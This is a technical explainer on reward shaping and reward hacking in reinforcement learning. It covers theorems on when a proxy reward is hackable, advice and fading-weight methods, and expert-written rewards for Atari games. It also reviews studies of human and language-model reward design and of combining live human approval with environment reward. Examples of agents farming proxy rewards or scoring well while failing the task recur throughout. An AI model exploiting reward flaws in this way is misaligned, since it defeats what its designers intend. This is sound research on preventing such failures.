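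The idea of the proof is simplest for an agent that may pick a policy at random before each episode. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, and the returns are rescaled so that these policies score 1 and 0. If a policy X scores 0.3 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, an agent that plays the best policy in 40 percent of episodes and the worst in the rest scores 0.4 on average under both. This mixture scores higher than X under the first reward but lower under the second, so the pair is hackable. Some such mixture exists unless every policy scores the same on both scales.

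If neither the environment reward nor the combined reward ranks all policies equally, the theorem implies that adding the expert's reward either preserves the whole ranking, as potential-based shaping does, or reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. The reversed pair need not include the best policy, so the addition may still be harmless.

The same theorem applies to the combined reward and the designer's real aim. Unless the expert has reproduced that aim exactly, apart from differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, some change in policy will raise the combined return but make the behaviour worse. This is true even if we consider only policies close to the optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones.

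With a finite list of policies, a reward can differ more from the owner's and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a combination above one the owner considers better. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rewarding every room equally can also be hackable if the owner values some rooms more than others. Equal rewards are safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot will rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5 to the owner.

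Skalse and colleagues presented a proof that unhackable pairs like these always exist for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that their theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are the discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state.

The paper also extends the argument from rewards to simulators, which matters because an expert will often choose β in simulation. If a simulator and the real environment do not rank all policies identically, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the two makes all policies equally good. The size of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001. Returns can then reach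 100, and a simple version of the paper's bound rules out only cases where one policy's return is more than 10 higher in the simulator and the other's is more than 10 higher in the real environment. The actual disagreements may be much smaller, but a β that barely works in simulation may not work on the real system.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, because training may never come across the pair of policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. Skalse and colleagues therefore call their definition "arguably too strict". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if its best policy is worse, by the true reward, than a chosen reference policy. If the reference is the unwanted policy, β = 3 would not count as a failure, because the agent's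 behaviour does not change, but β = 7 could count as one if the designer considers farming worse than the original fault.

### Turning advice about actions into shaping

Potentials guarantee safety, but they are an awkward way for people to give advice. An expert usually wants to recommend an action ("brake here") and has no natural number to attach to every state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well. In their *look-ahead advice* the extra reward is

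F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. Suppose the expert recommends action a in state s by setting Φ(s, a) to 1 and all other potentials to 0. Taking the recommended action then earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the reward by itself discourages it. The method makes up for this when the agent chooses an action. The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the value learned from the combined reward. At first all the Q values are zero and the agent follows the advice. As it learns, Q settles at the true value minus Φ(s, a), so adding Φ back gives the true value and the advice drops out.

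Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, wanted to spare the expert from specifying potentials at all. The expert writes any reward R†, and a second critic learns a potential from its negative. When this critic has converged, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Φ(s′, a′)).

Rearranging this shows that the average shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals R†(s, a). The agent therefore receives the expert's reward, apparently without any change to which behaviour is best. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q without any correction.

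The method was tested in a 20 by 20 grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start and an expert who gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse with training, because they learned to collect it in a cycle. With γ at 0.99, stepping right and left forever collects a discounted total of about 50 from the expert, while the shortest route to the goal collects about 32. Agents that used the learned potential reached the goal and learned faster than agents without advice.

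There is reason to doubt this argument, because a shaping reward that equals the expert's reward on average should change the best policy whenever the expert's reward would. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identifies the error. Shaping shifts the action values by the current potential Φ_t(s, a), so starting from zero removes the bias only at the first step. If the potential depended only on the state, every action in a state would shift by the same amount and the bias would not matter. Here the shift differs between actions and can change which one looks best.

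The earlier test had used only good advice, so it could not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid where the expert rewarded the agent for moving away from the goal. With γ at 0.3, entering the goal from a neighbouring cell is worth 1. If the expert's reward counts in full, stepping away and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back each time the agent chose an action fixed this, but with good advice the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without any. The learned potential becomes more negative for advised actions, so adding its latest value steers the agent away from them.

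### Weights and potentials that change during training

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with one they call *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES. One critic learns only from the environment reward, and a second learns Φ from the negative of the expert's reward as before. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The advice influences what the agent tries early in training but never enters the values it keeps. In the small grid, PIES found the best policy despite bad advice. In the large grid and a pole-balancing task, it learned faster with good advice than an agent without advice.

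The best fading speed depends on how good the advice is. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C in the small grid and got the best results with C = 5 for bad advice and C = 50 for good advice. An expert who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way. A poor choice slows training but does not change the policy the agent should eventually reach.

Fading out the expert's reward suits an environment reward that is correct but hard to learn from. If the environment reward is wrong, fading eventually makes the unwanted policy best again. In the example with three policies, suppose the expert starts with β = 5 and lets it fade. The intended policy is best at first, but the unwanted policy becomes best once β drops below 4. If training stops early or the agent has stopped exploring, it may keep the intended behaviour for a while, even though the objective no longer favours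 it.

Bahrpeyma brings methods of this kind into one framework. A reward that changes during training has the form

R′_k = R + F_k,

where R is the environment reward and F_k is the version of the extra reward after k revisions. The revisions may follow a fixed schedule or respond to new information, such as feedback from a person. Bahrpeyma separates these methods from three others: replacing the environment reward, redistributing it over steps or goals, and leaving it alone while influencing the agent in some other way, for instance through its choice of actions. The theorems on potential-based shaping apply directly only when the environment reward remains and the method adds something to it. Ways to combine human approval with action values, for example, may need separate proofs.

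The framework also ranks methods by how strongly they guarantee that the best policy is preserved. In the strongest class, the best policy stays the same throughout training. PIES belongs to the next class, where the agent recovers the original best policy only in the limit, as the advice loses its influence. Some methods adjust themselves based on the return under the original reward, but have no such proof.

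An expert can revise a potential during training and keep the strongest guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if the agent receives γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s), with the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters, and if the next step starts from that same new potential. Many deep learning methods store past steps and reuse them, which can break this pairing. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that a stored step led from a potential of 2 to one of 3, and the expert later doubles all potentials. A program that updates only the potential of the state entered will compute a reward of 6 − 2 = 4. Updating both gives 6 − 4 = 2, which is correct for the new potential. Even then, as Bahrpeyma notes, the agent is training on a series of different shaped rewards, and the theorem does not cover whether its learning remains stable.

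*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a more recent method that adjusts the bonus using the agent's own value estimates. The method lowers the bonus when it would make an action that is suboptimal under the environment reward look best, and raises it when it would make an optimal action look worse than it is. According to Bahrpeyma, this preserved the benefit of exploration bonuses in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than leaving the bonus out. The method preserves whichever policy is best under the environment reward, even if that reward favours the wrong policy.

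### Thresholds and priorities

An expert who needs to overrule the environment reward can also set a constraint instead of adding the two rewards together. Skalse and colleagues name constrained reinforcement learning as one alternative to maximising a single reward. In the example with three policies, the expert could require at least 10 in expert reward and let the agent maximise the environment reward among the policies that qualify. Expert reward above 10 then brings no benefit, so the agent has no incentive to farm it.

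Another option is a strict priority order, in which the agent first maximises one reward and uses the other only to choose between policies that tie. If the environment reward comes first, the expert's reward never overrules it. Skalse and colleagues proved that no single reward function can express such an order over all policies, except in trivial cases. The table shows which of the three policies each rule selects.

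| Rule | Farming earns 20 | Farming earns 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with β = 5 | Intended | Farming |
| β fading from 5 to 0 | Intended at first, unwanted at the end | Farming at first, unwanted at the end |
| At least 10 in expert reward | Intended | Intended |
| Expert reward first | Farming | Farming |
| Environment reward first | Unwanted | Unwanted |

Neither priority order yields the intended policy here. Putting the expert first works better when many policies can satisfy the expert completely, for example when the expert only requires that a robot never enter a certain area. The environment reward then determines which of the policies that stay out is best. When the expert's reward can always go a little higher, policies rarely tie on it, so the environment reward has almost no effect on which policy is chosen.

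The threshold is less reliable than the table suggests, because the agent is not limited to these three policies. When farming earns 30, an agent that farms in one third of its episodes and follows the unwanted policy in the others averages 10 in expert reward and 66.7 in environment reward. It meets the threshold on average and earns more than the intended policy's 60. Requiring 10 in every episode helps only if the agent can't switch policies partway through. A boat that can farm at a steady rate could collect its 10 points in the first third of the race and spend the rest in the lagoon.

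When farming earns 20 in expert reward, the agent would have to farm half the time to reach the threshold of 10, which leaves only 50 in environment reward. The intended policy is then best under the threshold, just as it is under a sum with β between 4 and 6. The threshold is easier to set, because the expert only has to know how much expert reward the intended behaviour earns, but the threshold has to be right. A threshold of 5 would let the agent follow the unwanted policy in half of its episodes and the intended one in the rest, while a threshold of 15 would make it farm half the time.

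A threshold on the expert's reward works where no weight does if the agent can't earn that reward a little at a time. If the expert gives a single reward of 10 for finishing the race, a boat that must earn 10 from the expert in every episode has to finish every race, however much reward it could collect in the lagoon.

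## What happens when experts write the extra reward by hand?

An expert who wants to add to a reward needs something to measure. The readable agents from the Pong example already compute suitable quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and Delfosse and colleagues built their expert reward from these:

expert reward = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ + …

Each g is the current value of one relation. The expert gives it a positive weight α to encourage larger values or a negative one to discourage them. There is no separate β because the weights α serve the same purpose.

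Delfosse and colleagues added expert-written rewards to three games. In Kangaroo, the game's score favoured the wrong behaviour. In Skiing, the reward for good behaviour came too late for the agent to connect it with its actions, and in Pong it came too rarely. The extra reward needed to change the best policy only in Kangaroo. In Skiing and Pong, it was meant to help the agent learn, ideally without changing the best policy. The experiments only show how the trained agents behaved, so we have to infer from the formulas and code whether the best policy stayed the same.

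### Kangaroo: paying for progress

In Kangaroo, the mother starts on the bottom floor and her joey is at the top. In the HackAtari study, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as much as pursuing the goal in the game's manual. Agents without guidance scored fairly well but never completed the level, while agents with the expert reward completed it every time.

The published code rewards the agent at each step for the distance it has just moved along the route to the joey. It rewards moving left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered floors, and it adds a fifth of any upward movement. Moving the wrong way along a floor is penalized at the same rate. The extra reward is zero at the start of an episode and just after the agent loses a life.

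Ignoring discounting, an agent therefore earns no extra reward by pacing back and forth, and its total for a run is the progress it makes between start and end. This resembles potential-based shaping with progress as the potential, except that the code does not set the potential to zero when the episode ends. An agent that ends beside the joey keeps the extra reward for the whole climb, while one that stays on the bottom floor gets none of it. This can make the rescue the best policy, if the reward for the climb exceeds what the agent loses by not punching monkeys.

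The code also lets the agent keep its reward when it dies halfway up and restarts at the bottom, so it could earn the same reward again with its next life. The trained agents did not do this.

It is less certain that the reward worked by changing the best policy, because the joey is also hard to find. In the HackAtari study, agents trained on a version without monkeys or falling coconuts scored 0, although there was nothing left to punch. They learned to reach the joey only when they also started on a random floor. A reward for every step of the climb would help agents find the joey even if it left the best policy unchanged. The reward was also not the only difference, because the guided agents had fewer inputs and lacked the actions that combine a direction with the punch button.

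### Skiing: paying for a position

In Skiing, the agent loses between 3 and 7 points at every step for elapsed time. It receives the reward for the gates, the pairs of flags a skier should pass between, only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags. The agent learned to ski to a point between them and stop there.

The formula in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign for this result. It adds the two distances, which would reward the agent for being far from the flags and drive it towards the edge of the slope. The accompanying text describes encouraging the agent to go between the flags, and it did, so the program presumably rewarded closeness. The formula in the main text instead uses the change in distance since the previous step. As printed, its sign is also reversed, since it rewards the agent when the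 distance grows.

The method likely failed because the reward depended on the agent's position, and the agent received it again at every step it stayed there. Suppose a position between the flags earns 1 per step and any other position earns less. With γ at 0.99, the value used in these experiments, an agent standing still between the flags earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in expert reward, and no moving agent can earn more.

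The game's time penalty should discourage stopping, but discounting weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching a finish 300 steps away reduces the discounted total of all future penalties by only about 5 percent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The reward for the gates shrinks to 5 percent of its size for the same reason. A reward for the change in distance would not have encouraged stopping, because the distance doesn't change while the skier stands still.

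Delfosse and colleagues kept the reward for closeness and added a second one for downhill speed. The guided agents then reached human scores, while the deep agents and the unguided readable ones did worse than random play. Speed is safer to reward here because it adds up to the length of the slope over a complete run, so the agent can collect the reward sooner but cannot collect more of it. The reward for closeness can still make stopping the best policy if its weight is too large relative to that of speed.

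### Pong: paying for a position that is almost right

An untrained Pong agent rarely scores. To beat the opponent, it has to hit the ball with one of the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, which sends the ball off at a steep angle. The ball can arrive at 156 different heights, and the opponent returns about 22 percent of the steep shots, so the agent's chance of winning an exchange is about 6/156 × 0.78, or 3 percent. Each attempt takes about 60 steps, so the agent should need about 2,000 steps to score its first point. Delfosse and colleagues measured an average of 2,230.

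They added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and winning shots then came about every 820 steps. The printed formula again has a plus sign in front of the distance, which would train the paddle to avoid the ball. But the text says the reward should fall as the distance grows, and the HackAtari study calls it a penalty on distance.

This addition can change the best policy as well. The paddle is 16 pixels high, and a steep shot requires its centre to be 5 to 8 pixels away from the ball, but the expert reward is highest when the two are level. If each pixel of distance reduces the reward by β per step, the agent loses up to 8β for every step that the paddle is off-centre for a steep shot, while a point is worth 1. With a large enough β, the agent would do best to keep returning flat shots and never try to score. The trained agents mastered the game, so the weight was evidently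 small enough to avoid this.

Delfosse and colleagues also observed that these agents did not rely on the opponent's paddle. This is a little surprising, because an agent that copies the opponent also stays nearly level with the ball and collects most of the extra reward. But the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so an agent that copies it earns less of the extra reward than one that follows the ball. The expert reward therefore encourages the agent to follow the ball, which the game's own score hardly does.

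### How often experts get rewards wrong

Researchers who knew Skiing well wrote the faulty reward, and they found the fault only because they watched the trained agent. Other studies suggest that such mistakes are common. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92 percent said by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty.

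The game is played on a four-by-four grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

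Even so, 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. Booth and colleagues trace this partly to how the experts thought about reward. They typically judged how good each situation was compared with the others, whereas the agent adds up the rewards over time. Suppose an expert writes:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Not hungry** | 0.95 | 1 |

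An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.81 per step without ever eating, even though the reward ranks both situations without hunger above both situations with it. An agent that eats averages only about 0.64 if the food is six steps from the water, because it earns nothing while walking back thirsty for each drink. The best reward found in earlier research gives nearly the same value to both hungry situations (−0.05 and −0.01), so waiting at the water earns nothing.

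A reward can also work for one training method and fail for another. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it beats an alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of settings. In their study, 68 percent of the experts overfit their reward to their choice of algorithm or its settings. The team also compared thousands of rewards and found that the rewards' rankings under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms were largely uncorrelated. A correction that works in one training run may therefore stop working when someone retrains the agent with another method.

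Published rewards have similar problems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving agents. Thirteen of them rewarded a way of driving and not only its results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight at all times. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

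Trial and error is especially risky when the agent used for testing is weak, because a reward that looks harmless in an early test can fail later even if nobody changes it. By 2022, researchers had found cases in which agents' behaviour changed abruptly once they passed a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

These studies concern complete rewards, not additions meant to correct a trained agent. An expert who writes an addition has a narrower job and can see what the agent does wrong. But the addition still has to produce the right total when combined with a reward someone else wrote, and the experts in Hungry Thirsty got this kind of calculation wrong.

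### What an expert can check before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What the expert asks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of acting, without a guarantee that this leaves the best policy alone? |
| Order of preference | When people agree that one run is better than another, does the reward rank them the same way? |
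| Risk tolerance | What chance of an accident would the best policy accept? |
| Loopholes | Do trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages? |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something that matters? |
| Redundant outcomes | Does it count the same thing twice? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust it to raise scores instead of measuring the outcome better? |
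| Incomplete description | Did the designer write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and how episodes end? |

Most of these checks need only pen and paper, but the check for loopholes needs trained agents. Most of the driving rewards failed the first three checks, and in some checks all of them failed.

A small example shows how the check on risk tolerance works. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is p, the average reward for setting out is 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is above zero whenever p is below 1/6. An agent trained on this reward would drive even with a 15 percent chance of crashing, rather than stay parked. Few people would accept that risk, but the three numbers look reasonable if you don't do this calculation.

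Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the check on preferences into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An expert ranks a set of recorded runs, and a program compares the ranking with the one that the reward gives. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, then without ties the coefficient is

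(P − Q) / (P + Q),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Ties make the denominator larger. In the driving example, take four options: a successful trip, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The reward puts the gamble above staying parked, and a sensible person does the opposite. They agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

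The score can miss a fault if the recorded runs don't include the behaviour that exploits it. In the earlier example with three policies, β = 7 put farming the expert reward first, the intended policy second and the unwanted one last. If the expert ranks only the intended and unwanted policies, the score is a perfect 1. If the expert also ranks a farming run, and puts it last, the score drops to −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of runs, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from a varied set of 12 runs correlated closely with those from 1,200.

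The score helped people in two small studies. When 11 practitioners chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the score and 93 percent of the time with it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on rewards from the six who saw the score landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The score didn't save much work, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

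Recording varied runs can be expensive or dangerous, for instance when the agent sets a patient's insulin doses. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) describes a method that doesn't need any. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then invents runs by choosing a total for each feature at random from a plausible range. It looks for a pair of runs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently, asks which is better, and uses the answers to fit the features' weights.

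This way of asking may help with the mistake that Booth and colleagues found, because each question is about totals over a whole run rather than single moments. But it has not yet been tested with human experts. In the experiments, the answers came from a known reward function or a language model, and the tests with a known reward used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, which would be a lot for a doctor to answer. People may also find it hard to judge invented runs that could never happen.

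### Do language models write better rewards?

Language models can take over much of the trial and error of writing rewards, and the rewards they write often produce higher scores than those written by humans. There is much less evidence that these rewards come closer to what the designer wants.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure for having a language model write rewards. The model receives a description of the task, often along with the simulator's code, and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the reward with the best result, and gives the model feedback for the next round. In one run of a system called Eureka, in which a simulated robot had to press a button, the best of eight rewards led to success in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none. A human expert makes the same kind of guesses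 but can rarely test eight at a time.

Many of the drafts are faulty. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the rewards that two such systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with a robot hand. With Eureka, 21.2 percent of the rewards gave no useful learning signal, and 10.4 percent let the agent collect a high reward while failing the task. With URDP, the figures were 12.6 and 4.7 percent. These rates can't be fairly compared with the 53 percent for human experts in Hungry Thirsty, because the tasks and the definitions of failure differ too much.

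Testing the drafts removes those that fail on the benchmark's score, but it cannot correct a fault in the score itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes simulated humanoids that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 reached at least 75 percent of the reference score, and two of the researchers judged all 9 unnatural. To test whether the score was at fault, the researchers programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both reached comparable scores. In another task, a simulated robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

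Some systems replace the score with a second model that estimates from images whether the agent has succeeded. Such a model would probably have missed the robot's force, which doesn't show in a picture. Even when people rated success from video, their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score only on simple manipulation tasks (0.78, compared with 0.36 on the tasks that involved helping patients).

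More detailed instructions don't reliably solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a language model to write a reward for insulin dosing from a very detailed description of what they wanted. Another model had written the description after seeing the actual code. For the version that put the patient's health first, the resulting reward had an alignment coefficient of only 0.21. When a language model used the same description to compare invented runs, the coefficient was 0.84. On one traffic task with a more realistic description, however, asking for the reward directly worked better.

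Language models can still be useful when the expert knows what to ask for. The game Seaquest gives points for shooting enemies but not for rescuing divers. In the HackAtari study, after a person had found this fault and decided what the agent should do instead, a language model wrote a reward for rescues, and agents learned from it successfully.

An expert who chooses between several draft rewards also has to test them at the right time. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compared the results. While the agent was still weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a reward useful only for getting started. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, training from the beginning on the reward closest to the task gave a final success rate of 2.2 percent. Starting with the easier reward and switching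 after a short warm-up gave 16.3 percent. An expert who chooses after one short early trial may therefore reject the reward that would work best later.

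## How can live approval and disapproval be combined with the environment's reward?

An expert who can't express good behaviour as a formula can often still recognise it. In the simplest arrangement, the expert watches the agent act and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove. Counting each press as an extra reward tends to work worse than the alternatives, partly because people don't give approval as though the agent were going to add it up.

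### Predicting what the trainer would approve of

TAMER (Teaching Agents Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the trainer's verdicts. Each button press provides an example of a state, an action and the trainer's verdict. TAMER uses regression to fit a function, Ĥ(s, a), to these examples, so it can predict the verdict even for states and actions the trainer has never judged. The agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. People need roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so when the agent acts quickly, TAMER spreads each verdict over the actions the agent took during that interval before the press.

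The agent does not try to accumulate approval over time. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why using chess. The environment reward is zero for every move until the game ends, so a blunder and a brilliant move earn the same immediate reward. A trainer who knows chess can foresee the consequences of a blunder and disapprove immediately. Approval is therefore more like an action value than a reward, because it already accounts for later consequences. An agent that added up approval over the whole game would count the same consequences many times.

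In the mountain-car task, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. TAMER agents trained by 19 people learned this quickly, but many ordinary reinforcement learning agents overtook them after more episodes. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed. They describe the environment reward as poor in information but flawless, because it defines the task in their experiments. The reward does not define the intended task for an agent like the boat in CoastRunners.

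### Four ways to use the predictions

Knox and Stone first tried eight ways of combining Ĥ with the environment reward, and four of them largely worked. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared these four on two tasks. R is the environment reward, Q the learned action value and β the weight on the human's contribution:

- Reward shaping adds the prediction to the reward: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
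- Q augmentation adds it to the action value, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its values.
- Action biasing uses the same sum, Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but only to choose an action.
- Control sharing lets Ĥ choose the action with probability min(β, 1). Otherwise the agent chooses in its usual way.

Reward shaping here is plain addition, without the potentials that would protect the best policy.

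Suppose a car at the foot of the hill can go left, to gain momentum, or right. Every step gives a reward of −1. The agent currently estimates Q = −10 for left and −9 for right, so it prefers right. But left leads to a state worth −6 and right to one worth −8, so the true values are −7 and −9. The trainer's model predicts +1 for left, −1 for right, and 0 for the actions that follow. β is 0.8, there is no discounting or random exploration, and each update moves a value halfway to its new estimate.

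| Method | Action taken | New estimate for that action | Q afterwards (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human | Right | −1 − 8 = −9 | −10, −9 |
| Reward shaping | Right | −1 − 0.8 − 8 = −9.8 | −10, −9.4 |
| Q augmentation | Left, since −9.2 beats −9.8 | −1 − 6 = −7, for Q′ | −8.9, −9 |
| Action biasing | Left, since −9.2 beats −9.8 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −8.5, −9 |
| Control sharing | Left, with probability 0.8 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −8.5, −9 |

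With reward shaping, the trainer's view does not affect the current action and affects later ones only through the updates. The value of right sinks towards −9.8 but never falls below −10, so the agent keeps going right until it tries left by chance. With action biasing, the agent tries left at once and learns from the environment's reward that left is better, so it would then go left even if the trainer's model were removed.

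Q augmentation also sends the agent left, but the update compares the new estimate with Q′, which already includes the trainer's 0.8. The trainer's contribution therefore cancels out as the agent learns, as it does in look-ahead advice, which works in nearly the same way.

### Steering actions works better than changing values

In mountain car, Knox and Stone used approval models from two trainers and ran each method at least 40 times for 500 episodes. In the other task, cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Here they used a single model, which one of them had trained. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both TAMER alone and reinforcement learning alone, on both total reward over the run and performance at the end.

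Action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria in both tasks. Q augmentation met them only in cart-pole, where it still did significantly worse than those two. Reward shaping helped in mountain car, but in cart-pole even its best weight made no significant difference. Knox and Stone conclude that methods do better the more directly they affect the choice of action and the less they interfere with the value update.

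These results use the best weight for each method, which an expert would not know in advance. But action biasing and control sharing also performed best across the range of weights tested. The evidence comes from only two small tasks and three models of approval.

### Letting the trainer's influence fade

In those experiments the trainer had finished before reinforcement learning began, so for every method except Q augmentation the program could simply shrink β after each episode. If a trainer steps in halfway through learning, the trainer's influence should instead be strong in situations the trainer has just dealt with and weak elsewhere.

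Knox and Stone divide the space of states and actions into overlapping regions and give each region a *trace* between 0 and 1. While the trainer is teaching, the traces of the regions the agent is in go up, to at most 1. At every step without teaching, all traces shrink by a constant factor. The weight for the current state and action is then

β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the entries in f),

where e is the list of traces, f records how strongly the current state and action belong to each region, and c is the maximum weight. Suppose there are two regions, with traces of 0.9 and 0.1. In a state that belongs 0.8 to the recently taught region and 0.2 to the other, β is 0.74c. With the memberships reversed, it is 0.26c. If the trainer walks away, both fall towards zero and the environment reward takes over.

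They tested this with action biasing and control sharing, again with one of the authors as the trainer. Sessions took about 8 minutes in mountain car and 15 in cart-pole, which limited each condition to three runs, too few for statistical significance. All conditions did better than reinforcement learning alone. Even in the condition closest to it, where training began only after 25 episodes of cart-pole, the agent earned almost twice as much reward.

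A trained agent's earlier learning could interfere with an expert's corrections. Knox and Stone compared agents that had learned for 20 or 25 episodes before human training with agents that received it from the start, counting only the episodes after human training began. The experienced agents did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. However, their earlier learning came from a correct reward.

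### Approval as evidence

β is still hard to choose, because the right value depends on how large the rewards are and how reliable the trainer is. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids this choice with a method called Advise, which treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, rather than converting it into a reward or a value.

The method assumes that each label is correct with probability C. Let Δ be the number of times the trainer has called an action right, minus the number of times the trainer has called it wrong. The probability that the action is a good one is then

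C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

When C is 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 with no labels and 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, with two net approvals. If the trainer is right only half the time, C is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 however many labels there are.

The reinforcement learner estimates the probability that each action is best from its experience of the environment reward. Advise multiplies this by the probability estimated from the trainer's feedback, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose that exactly one of two actions is best, and the learner gives left a probability of 0.3 and right 0.7. Two net approvals for left give it a probability of 0.94 from feedback, so the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.282 for left and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042 for right. After rescaling, the agent goes left with a probability of about 87 percent. The trainer's influence depends on how much evidence has come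 from the trainer and from the environment, and no one has to set a weight.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is the learner without feedback and 1 is the best possible score, their results with perfect feedback after every action were:

| Method | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|
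| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 |

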